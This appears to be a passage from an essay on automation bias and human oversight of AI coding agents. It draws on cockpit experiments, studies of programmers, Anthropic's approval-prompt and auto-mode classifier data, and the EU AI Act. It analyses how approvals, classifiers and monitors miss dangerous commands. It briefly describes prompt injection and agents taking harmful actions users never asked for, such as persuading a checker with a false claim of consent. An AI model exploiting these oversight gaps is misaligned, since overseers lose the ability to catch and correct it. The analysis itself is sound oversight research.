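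The pair would then perform better while looking less like a single agent. Once the tests are written, the coding agent can work overnight without the developer until its code passes them. This is much closer to a client giving a contractor a detailed specification than to two freestyle chess players studying the same position together.

A later model might also write the tests better. The company would then have no performance reason to involve the developer in the migration, although Rockbach and colleagues accept that ethical, legal or organisational concerns can settle who keeps control even when another arrangement would do better. Somebody would also still have to decide whether the company wants the new format. An accuracy score can't replace that decision, because it measures how well the migration meets a goal that somebody has already chosen. The overnight developer acts as a principal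 by choosing that goal before going home.

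## Whether automation bias belongs to the person or to the pair

A machine can worsen a person's judgement, just as people worsened a machine's good answers about the fake hotel reviews. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, someone fails to respond to a problem because the automated system didn't flag it. In an error of commission, someone follows an automated instruction without checking it, or despite information that contradicts it.

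The developer would make an error of omission by missing the garbled addresses, and an error of commission by approving the deletion despite a failed test on the screen.

Nobody can make either automation bias error without an automated system, so perhaps the fault lies in how person and machine work together, even though the term suggests a fault in the person. A company will probably order more training if it blames the developer, but it might change the approval prompts if it blames the pairing.

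### Students with and without an automated aid

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) calls the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. The details are in Skitka's report to NASA, in *Automation*. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol aligned with a moving target, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could make mistakes, but said the gauges and map were always accurate.

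On six of the 100 events each student faced, the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions (65%), and only one student followed none.

The aid nevertheless improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who didn't. They estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right about 94% of the time, so their errors are hard to explain by overestimation of its accuracy. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, which is a better clue to the cause.

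Professional pilots make such errors too. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. Afterwards, they said the warning alone would not have been enough evidence. Some pilots may believe they have checked when they haven't. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots explaining their decisions were likely to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared.

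### Whether a second person helps

Airliners have two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. Skitka et al. (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether having two people protects against automation bias. In the same simulator, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch for events while working through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

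The experimenters also varied the instructions they gave the students. They told some students that they could check the aid's output, and others that they must. They taught a third group about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

Pairs did no better than people working alone. Across the experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events the aid failed to announce (errors of omission) and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions (errors of commission). Neither the order to check nor the word "Verify" made a reliable difference. Teaching students about these errors reduced errors of commission to 2.59, from 3.84 among those told only that they could check, but did not reduce errors of omission.

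If two people each independently missed 31% of events, the average here, both would miss the same event about 10% of the time. The pairs missed far more, so each student must have watched less carefully, or both must have overlooked the same things. People tend to make less effort in a group, and Skitka thinks this also happens when the other member is a computer. The multiplication problems may have made the second student less useful than a dedicated observer. But a second developer asked to approve database commands would have other work too, so a company shouldn't expect two approvers to catch many more errors than one.

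### A flaw in the person or misplaced attention

These results can be read in two ways. The first is that people are lazy or too deferential, and that training should correct this. Skitka's explanations, that people like to take mental short cuts and may treat a computer as an authority, partly fit this reading. The fall in errors of commission after training also fits it.

On the other reading, the pair allocates attention badly. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued for a view like this in a 2010 review. When several tasks compete for someone's attention, the person gives less of it to those the machine seems to be handling. This works well until the machine fails at something nobody is watching. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that such lapses affect both experts and novices, and both individuals and teams, and that training and instructions can't reliably prevent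 them. If they are right, we should look for the cause in how often the machine makes mistakes, when it makes them, how it presents its output, and what else the person has to do.

One of Skitka's later studies supports the attentional account. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges indicated that the other was failing. They also learned how reliable each source was. Overall, they showed no preference for the computer and mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. So people in the simulator seem to have followed wrong instructions because they didn't look at the gauges, not because they looked and believed the computer anyway. This evidence is only suggestive, since students answering a questionnaire have plenty of time to consider both sources.

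Alberdi et al. (2009) object even to the term "over-reliance", because it can mislead people about the causes of these errors. They point out that training and new procedures are the favoured responses but don't address every cause. Someone might miss a garbled Japanese address because they trusted the agent too much, because they were reading something else, or because they didn't know what a correct one looks like.

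Automation bias may belong to the person even though it disappears when the machine does. A person with hay fever sneezes only when there is pollen in the air, but the allergy is still theirs. The error rate does belong to the pair, as it did with Woods and Sorkin's alarms, but that doesn't make the pair an agent with a bias of its own.

### Programmers and silent defects

The older experiments used gauges and buttons. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied people working with a coding agent. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said they stopped thinking about the system's work after seeing it do a good job. Another had gone back to checking carefully after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

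They then asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks each. In every task, the agent wrote a function and put it directly into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, or ask the agent questions. The code had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could hand it in. According to the instructions, these checks covered only basic functionality.

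The researchers controlled what the agent produced. In two of the six tasks, its code was correct. In another two, the code had a visible failure, which the automatic checks caught and a comment pointed out. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement but passed the checks. One silent-defect task had no usable result, which left 71 silent-defect tasks.

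Participants fixed the defect in 28 of those 71 tasks. In 79% of the misses for which they rated their confidence, they rated it four or five out of five, so they usually believed the work they handed in was sound.

They weren't idle either. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did some checking beyond what the study required. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far the checking got:

| What participants did | Silent-defect tasks |
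|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required automatic checks | 65 of 71 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's particular requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from this evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 found in other ways |

One task shows why extensive checking achieved little. The code had to calculate a customer's balance from approved, refunded and cancelled charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Testing a cancelled charge was sensible but would miss the defect. To find it, a participant had to try something like a charge followed by an equal refund and notice that the balance wasn't zero.

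Most of these participants made an effort but directed it at the wrong thing, which is closer to the attentional account than to simple laziness. But attention isn't the whole explanation, because people also need to know where to look. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents was not associated with success. The groups were small, with six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern is plausible because frequent use of agents doesn't teach someone how refunds should work.

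Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code. But they also spent 62% of their time not typing when they caught the defect, compared with 43% when they missed it, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. A company that measured oversight by counting clicks and messages could therefore rate its most careful reviewers as its least active. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict who would catch a defect.

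After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. They fixed 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were more relevant and they interpreted the results better. Their confidence did not become more accurate. The improvement gives some support to training, but one participant reported suspecting "a trap in the questions", and someone who has learned to expect traps in an experiment may not expect them at work.

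A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when they had completed one correct task in between. The second figure comes from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. Overall, participants caught about 40% of silent defects whether these came before or after a visible failure. If the effect is real, it's hard to call the bias a fixed trait, since a single success changed how similar people checked the next piece of code.

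### When saying "no" takes more work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested several possible causes on a much larger group. They recruited 2,784 people online to check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions, which an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves so they could control the errors.

Half the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. As a result, they rejected fewer figures, which meant accepting more wrong ones but also rejecting fewer correct ones. They were slightly more accurate, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for other factors. In Woods's terms, the extra work changed people's response criterion but not their sensitivity.

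The outcome can be worse even when accuracy is the same. If the developer wrongly rejects a deletion command, the migration takes a little longer, but wrongly accepting it may destroy the addresses. Approval prompts often make accepting easier than rejecting, because the developer can press "yes" in a moment but has to explain what to do instead after pressing "no".

A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, though it was only 75 pence. It also didn't matter whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong. Visible failures did affect programmers, but participants here were not told about the early errors and had to find them themselves.

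Participants who viewed AI less favourably were more accurate, because they accepted fewer wrong figures. This is good evidence that the person matters, although fewer than half the participants completed the attitude survey. Knowledge seems to have mattered too. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a company's emissions. A more suspicious person would not necessarily have known those rules.

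### When a check is worth making

Even a perfectly attentive developer wouldn't check everything. Suppose a check takes one minute and always catches an error if there is one, and that an undetected error costs the developer 600 minutes of repairs. If the probability of an error is p, each check saves an average of 600p minutes. It is therefore worth making only if

600p > 1, or p > 1/600.

If the agent makes one mistake in 1,000 commands, the developer spends 1,000 minutes on checks to save 600 minutes of repairs. Skipping the checks is reasonable, but the developer will eventually make an error of omission or commission.

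Real checks miss some errors, which makes them less worthwhile. If the developer caught about 39% of errors, the rate at which participants caught silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*, a check would be worthwhile only when more than one command in about 237 was wrong. So people who are bad at checking have less reason to check, unless checking makes them better at it.

The developers interviewed in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) seem to reason in a similar way. All 17 used coding agents regularly at work, and 12 came from one large technology company. They rarely watched an agent while it ran, preferring to plan the work with it beforehand, divide the task into small pieces and review the result. The review was hard because they hadn't written the code, and whenever the agent fixed one problem they felt they had to read everything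 again in case it had changed something else.

Many developers therefore took shortcuts. They judged the agent's work by its plan, assuming it had done what the plan said, or treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues call this efficient rather than perfect oversight. The developers also checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. This looks more like a sensible use of limited time than a bias, but developers who treat passing tests as a guarantee can miss silent defects.

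The calculation also depends on knowing how often the agent makes mistakes. A developer who misses a silent defect will probably count that task as a success, so their estimate of p will be too low. They may then check less and miss more. The high confidence of the programmers who missed defects suggests this is a danger.

Skipping a check can also be reasonable for the developer and bad for everyone else. Suppose an undetected error takes up 600 minutes of the developer's time and another 5,400 minutes of the customers' time, as they chase lost parcels and correct their records. If one command in 2,000 is wrong, a one-minute check saves the developer an average of only 0.3 minutes, but it saves the developer and customers together 3 minutes. Skipping the check therefore gains the developer an average of 0.7 minutes and loses the customers 2.7. Training in probability would not change this,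 because the developer has already done the sum correctly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, make a similar point about AI companies, which may invest too little in safety because many of the harms fall on other people.

### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

The skill a person brings to the work may not last once they share it with a machine, as Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of automation* explains. As the machine takes over more of a task, its operator gets less practice and understands less of what is going on. But the operator still has to step in when the machine fails, often in the hardest cases. Better automation can therefore leave people less able to deal with its remaining failures.

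Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to follow a lot of fast-moving information and answer repeated requests for approval, and eventually stops paying close attention. The agent also does the work that would have kept the user's skills fresh, and new users may never acquire those skills.

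Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. AI developers often treat users' approval as a sign of success and train on it. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful checking even less likely. The user and the agent would then each be making the other worse, and it would be misleading to attribute the problem to either one alone. But they present the loop as a risk and don't show that it has happened.

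There is some evidence that skills decline. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by about 6% within three months of the introduction of AI assistance. But such studies are mostly about *using* AI, and it's less clear how overseeing it affects people. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people with more experience of agents were no worse at catching defects. This suggests that agents don't quickly erode the necessary skills, but the evidence is weak because the study had only 36 participants.

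Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives users pages to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. Agents are also changing faster than people can get used to them. These points show that adaptation will be difficult, but not that it won't happen, and the programmers who saw their results improved within a single session.

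Other critics expect that better explanations and records of the agent's actions will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help. But an explanation can be wrong or make people trust a system too much, and reading one takes attention. Better software also can't help much if an organisation assigns the review to someone who is exhausted or doesn't understand the work.

The last objection is that AI systems will eventually behave well enough to make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown this, and that training a system on the approval of inattentive people may teach it the wrong behavior. The objection is partly right, because if errors became rare enough, most checks would not be worth doing, even counting the harm to third parties they might prevent. But companies would need to know how rare errors were, and users who had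 stopped checking couldn't tell them.

### Remedies for the person and for the pair

Most familiar remedies assume that the person needs to know more or try harder. The attentional account instead suggests changing what the person sees and when. The evidence for each kind of remedy is uneven:

| Remedy | What it assumes has gone wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching people about automation bias | They don't know the danger | Reduced errors of commission but not of omission |
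| Telling people to verify, or displaying "Verify" | They need a reminder | No reliable effect in the crew study |
| Paying a bonus for accuracy | They aren't trying hard enough | No effect in the annotation experiment |
| Adding a second person | One person can't watch everything | No improvement in the crew study |
| Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice | The advice comes too early and shapes their judgement | Mitchell and colleagues expect it to prevent this |
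| Planting known errors | Real errors are too rare to keep people alert | A proposal, which would also measure how many errors people miss |

Another common suggestion is to make people accountable. Mosier and colleagues found that telling pilots they were accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. A company can't create that feeling just by adding the developer's name to a log.

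To decide before seeing the AI's advice, the developer could choose ten difficult addresses, write down how each should look in the new format, and only then open the agent's version. They wouldn't have to resist a plausible answer while trying to think of their own. This could also help with errors of omission, provided the developer chooses the addresses. If the agent chose them, the developer might still never look at the Japanese ones. This takes time, so it makes more sense before the deletion than before every command.

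Planted errors can make checking worth the developer's time. Suppose one command in 100 contains a harmless planted error, and anyone who misses one has to attend a two-hour training session. Skipping a one-minute check would then lose the developer an average of 1.2 minutes, even if the agent never makes a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a company could use the results to judge employees' performance. Developers might also learn to recognise planted errors without getting any better at finding real ones.

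Some other remedies on the list reduce how much a person has to check. Software can test whatever doesn't require judgement, and the agent can present related changes together instead of asking for approval thirty times. Others protect the person's abilities through breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. These don't fit neatly under either reading. A developer who has forgotten how to write a conversion script has a personal weakness, but how the company arranged the work may have caused it.

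Users may not welcome the remedies that work best. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people tend to dislike systems that reduce their overreliance. A developer who loses little from an error has good reason to turn such a system off, so the company may have to keep it on to protect the customers whose addresses are at risk.

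## What a claim of human oversight is worth when the overseer is in the loop

The customers whose addresses are at risk never see the developer at work. They have only the company's assurance that a human approved every command. Someone who regards the rubber-stamping developer as part of the agent could argue that this assurance is almost worthless:

1. A check makes a process safer only if it catches errors that the process would otherwise let through, so it must not share those errors.
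2. An approver who sees only what the agent loop shows, and only when the loop shows it, will usually share its errors.
3. This person's approval therefore adds little to the safety of the loop.
4. If the approver is also part of the agent, "a human approved it" reports only that the agent approved its own action.

Suppose the coding agent assumes that every address has a street name. It writes the script on this assumption, tests the script on addresses with street names, and shows the developer ten of the results. All ten look right, so the developer approves the deletion. The company can point to a test, a sample and a human approval, but all three depend on the same assumption, and the Japanese addresses are lost anyway.

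### Insiders who check well and outsiders who don't

Even if the developer is part of the agent, and the agent has in some sense approved its own action, requiring that approval may still prevent mistakes. An airliner's second pilot belongs to the same joint system as the first and still catches the first pilot's mistakes. Internal auditors work for the company whose accounts they examine, but their findings are useful if they can see the original invoices and don't answer to the manager who filed them.

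Being outside the hybrid agent doesn't guarantee a good check either. An external auditor who reads only the finance department's summary will miss whatever the summary leaves out.

The source of the checker's information matters more. In the cockpit that Hutchins describes, comparing both dials with the speed card will expose a marker that one pilot set wrongly. It won't reveal that the booklet is open at the wrong card, because both dials will match that card. To catch that mistake, somebody has to check the card against the aircraft's weight.

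The overlap between two checks can matter as much as their accuracy. In the earlier example of merged lists, a test that found 80% of the garbled addresses and a developer who found 70% caught 94% between them, because their errors were independent. They would have caught only 80% if the developer had noticed nothing the test missed, and all of them if the developer had noticed everything it missed. In general, for two checks that miss a share m₁ and m₂ of errors,

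share that both miss = m₁m₂ + c,

where c is the covariance of their misses. It is positive when the two tend to miss the same errors, zero when their misses are unrelated, and negative when each tends to catch what the other misses. In the example, m₁m₂ is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and c could be anything from −0.06 to 0.14.

The first three steps of the argument therefore hold in a weaker form. An approval is worth less the more the approver's errors overlap with the loop's, whether the approver is inside or outside the boundary. The fourth step adds nothing to this. How much the errors overlap in practice is an empirical question, and the second premise could be false for a developer who has information the loop lacks.

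### How often people catch a dangerous command

According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code accept 97% of approval prompts. When Claude presents a plan for approval instead, they reject 39%.

Neither figure proves how carefully people review. If 999 commands in 1,000 are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them, and people may reject a plan simply because they have changed their minds. But the difference between the figures may reflect what users have to judge and how often. Users reviewing a plan decide whether it matches what they want, which they know better than the agent does. To answer an approval prompt, they often have to judge something the agent may know better, such as what a long shell command will do, and it may be their fortieth prompt of the afternoon.

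Anthropic also ran an experiment to test whether people notice dangerous commands. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier behind auto mode, a language model that reviews actions in place of the user, and it blocked 937 (89%).

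Testers also got worse during a session, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rejection rate stayed the same.

These figures make it possible to estimate what "a human approved it" tells a customer about a single command. By Bayes' rule,

odds of danger after approval = odds before × P(approve | dangerous) / P(approve | safe).

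The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. Users in general approve 97% of all prompts, and since most commands are presumably safe, this is roughly their approval rate for safe ones. Approval therefore multiplies the odds that a command is dangerous by 0.864/0.97, or about 0.89. If one proposed command in 1,000 is dangerous, so are about 0.89 in 1,000 approved commands. Late in a long session, the factor is 0.95/0.97, or about 0.98, so approval gives the customer almost no evidence that a command is safe.

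The same calculation for the classifier also needs the rate at which it blocks ordinary commands, since a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command and be useless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a rate of 0.4% for an earlier version. The classifier's approval would then lower the odds that a command is dangerous by a factor of 0.11/0.996, to about one in 9,000. Both results are rough, because they combine figures from different groups of people and different versions of the software, but the difference between the results is far too large to be explained by those mismatches.

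### What the person adds to the classifier

A company might reply that it uses both checks. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and that testers rejected only six that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
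| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone missed 116 commands, the tester alone missed 910, and the two together would have missed 110. A company that used both could truthfully advertise human approval of every command, although the tester would have caught only six that the classifier missed.

The testers were less likely to notice a dangerous command when the classifier had missed it, so they contributed less than their overall catch rate would suggest. If the two checks had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught 13.6% of the classifier's 116 misses, or about 16. They caught six, a bigger shortfall than chance would usually produce. The covariance between the two checks' misses is positive but only about 0.01, because the classifier missed so few dangerous commands.

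The classifier can't have caused the testers to make the same errors, since each judged the commands separately. Some commands probably looked less dangerous than others to both people and software. Keeping two checkers apart is therefore not enough to make their errors independent.

Anthropic tried to make the classifier independent of the agent it checks. The classifier sees the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run, but not the agent's own messages or the results of its earlier actions. This keeps the agent from persuading it with a plausible excuse, such as claiming that the user had already agreed. A developer reading the agent's confident account of the migration has no such protection. In Anthropic's tests, a version of the classifier that could read everything was worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. But the agent and the classifier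 are both Claude models, so they could share blind spots from their training.

The classifier also lacks some information that the user has. On 52 real actions that had gone beyond the user's wishes, the earlier version missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, asking an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change isn't clear consent to overwriting the project's history. Users know best what they meant, so a human check could add most in these cases.

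The experiment gave the testers little chance to show this. They worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no database or customers of their own to protect. The hands-on developer knows that the sales team still uses the old address field, which the agent and the classifier may not have been told. The figure of six in 116 may therefore underestimate what an attentive project owner would add.

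### How far to trust the experiment

Other features of the experiment could have affected the result in either direction. People may take more care with their own work than with a stranger's test project. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which usually encourages care, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, which made them easier to spot than a script that drops a line from some foreign addresses.

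Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it had a commercial reason to hope that users could safely stop approving commands. It says in the same announcement that business-plan customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more proposed code changes. It compared the classifier with a typical person clicking through prompts, which is a fair comparison for choosing a default setting but a less useful one for deciding how to delete a customer database. In its earlier account, Anthropic says that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

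Evidence from real use is consistent with the experiment but weaker. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and may have chosen differently for different jobs. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is overall.

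The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant requests for confirmation don't lead to safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the planted commands. He worries less about accidents than about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test such attacks in 72 scenarios. None succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with the permission checks switched off, so almost all the protection in this test came from the models. A good safety record doesn't show that a check works, because there may have been little for it to catch.

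The classifier's miss rate also depends heavily on the test:

| What the classifier had to catch | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's wishes (earlier version) | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders (earlier version) | 5.7% |
| 1,053 planted commands | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, before and after improvements | 12%, then 7% |

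The 17% figure is the most realistic of these but also the least precise, because it is based on about nine misses and is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%. Anyone who quotes a catch rate for a person or a program therefore needs to say which errors they used in the test.

### Watching instead of approving

Users can oversee an agent by interrupting it as well as by approving its commands one by one. In February 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default, Anthropic published a study of how its users' habits change with experience. Newer users let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By about their 750th session, users did so more than 40% of the time. But they also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users who had completed around ten sessions.

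Anthropic concludes that experienced users may still be exercising oversight, but by monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong rather than approving each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less favorable account of the same data, saying that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, because the rate of interruption nearly doubled with experience, yet even experienced users interrupted fewer than one turn in ten.

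More interruptions don't necessarily mean better oversight. A user who is asked to approve every command can refuse at the prompt instead of interrupting, so the increase may partly replace those refusals. Some interruptions only add a request or correct a misunderstanding. People still using the product after 750 sessions may also differ from those who gave up early. Above all, the study doesn't report how many harmful actions users stopped in time, so it has no equivalent of the 13.6% from the later experiment.

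An interruption can come too late. An approval prompt comes before the action, but a person who is watching may notice a deletion only once it has begun. Often this doesn't matter, because most actions can be reversed even if someone notices the problem an hour later. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, a model classified only 0.8% as irreversible. But deleting the old address field is irreversible unless there is a good backup, so watching is a poor substitute for approval at that step.

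People also seem to check less when the work is harder. In the same sample, humans had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. The agent partly makes up for this by stopping to ask questions. On the hardest tasks, Claude Code does this more than twice as often as its user interrupts it. These questions are valuable when only the user knows the answer. But an agent that wrongly assumes every address has a street name has no reason to ask about it, so an overseer who waits for questions still depends on the agent to notice its own mistakes.

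Other users approve actions long before the agent proposes them. According to the August announcement, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule by June 2026 that approves certain shell commands in advance. Almost all of those users had rules broad enough to permit practically anything. If the developer wrote such a rule in March and the agent deleted the address field in June, a human did in a sense approve the command, but no human saw it before it ran.

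Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval for every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. It suggests asking instead whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene effectively. The planted-command experiment supports the advice against requiring approval for every action, but the suggested test needs separate evidence, because someone in a position to intervene may never notice that they should.

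### What European law requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act is one of the most detailed legal descriptions of human oversight. It covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that assess job applicants, students or borrowers, or serve as safety components in products like medical devices. Migrating an ordinary customer database is not one of the listed uses, so the three developers could probably ignore the article, but it is still a useful standard for judging the company's claim.

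It requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people who do the overseeing must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for signs of malfunction;
- remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias;
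- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

The phrase "in a safe state" matters for agents. If the developer stops the migration halfway, some customers may have addresses only in the old format and others only in the new one, and the old and new software may both malfunction. A stop button is useful only if engineers have planned for what happens after someone presses it.

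The article adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The word "separately" is the closest the article comes to requiring independence. The requirement is sensible, given how little a second person helped in the crew experiment, but two people who look separately at the same blurred photograph may still make the same mistake. EU or national law can also waive the rule for police, border and asylum work, where a false identification could do great harm.

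None of this applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. Under the amended *Article 113*, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems for uses such as recruitment and credit. It will apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

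In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they are not convinced it does so in the right way. The provider has to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, but the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system, where workload and incentives help to cause it. A separate article requires that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary skills, but doesn't extend the duty about automation bias to it.

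Awareness is also a weak requirement. The testers might all have agreed, if asked, that people tend to click through prompts. The rubber-stamping developer could still approve everything despite having an excellent manual, a warning about automation bias and a stop button.

It will be hard to show that anyone has broken the rule. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that proving automation bias often requires knowing what the correct decision would have been, and for many decisions nobody knows. There may be no agreed answer to whether a particular applicant deserved a loan. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) similarly finds that traditional product testing can't easily establish whether human oversight is effective. An inspector can press a stop button to check that it works, but that doesn't show whether a tired person would have pressed it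 in time. Planted errors avoid part of this problem, because whoever plants them knows the right answer.

### Whether to require human oversight at all

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms, and found two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. Second, the promise of human oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. On this view, requiring oversight can be worse than not requiring it, because it gives the public a false sense of security and lets agencies and their suppliers avoid responsibility.

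Green proposes overseeing the institution instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The planted-command experiment strongly supports Green's first point for approval prompts. The broader claim that people can't oversee algorithms is less certain. Users reject many plans, expert programmers found more than half of the silent defects in their code, and people who were better than the AI at a task usually improved its results. Green's proposal allows for this, because an agency could go ahead if it had evidence that its overseers were effective. A stronger objection is that the procedure is slow and would be excessive for a small database migration. But the company could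 adopt the central idea at little expense by testing its developers' ability to catch errors before it tells customers that they do.

### Tracking and tracing

If the company gave up on approval prompts, could the migration still be under human control? The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control", mainly with autonomous weapons and self-driving cars in mind. They adapted the conditions from a theory of when people are responsible for their actions.

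The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. "The system" includes people and institutions as well as software. If the designers and users have good reason not to delete an address field while some addresses are garbled, the migration should stop when some are. The hands-on developer helps the migration meet this condition by noticing the garbled addresses. The rubber-stamping developer contributes nothing to it, because they would approve the deletion whether or not the addresses were intact. The overnight developer's migration might still meet it with no one watching, if good tests block the deletion. So having a human in the loop is neither necessary nor sufficient for tracking.

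The *tracing* condition requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The rubber-stamping developer seems to qualify if they had time to read the prompts. If the company demanded several hundred approvals a day, no developer could have understood what they were approving, and the manager who set the pace is a better candidate. Holding the developer responsible in that case would make them one of Elish's moral crumple zones.

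Customers might take "a human approved it" to mean that somebody would have stopped a bad command, which is roughly the tracking condition, or that somebody will answer for it, which is closer to the tracing condition. An approval log can help establish who will answer for a command even when it is no evidence that anyone would have stopped a bad one.

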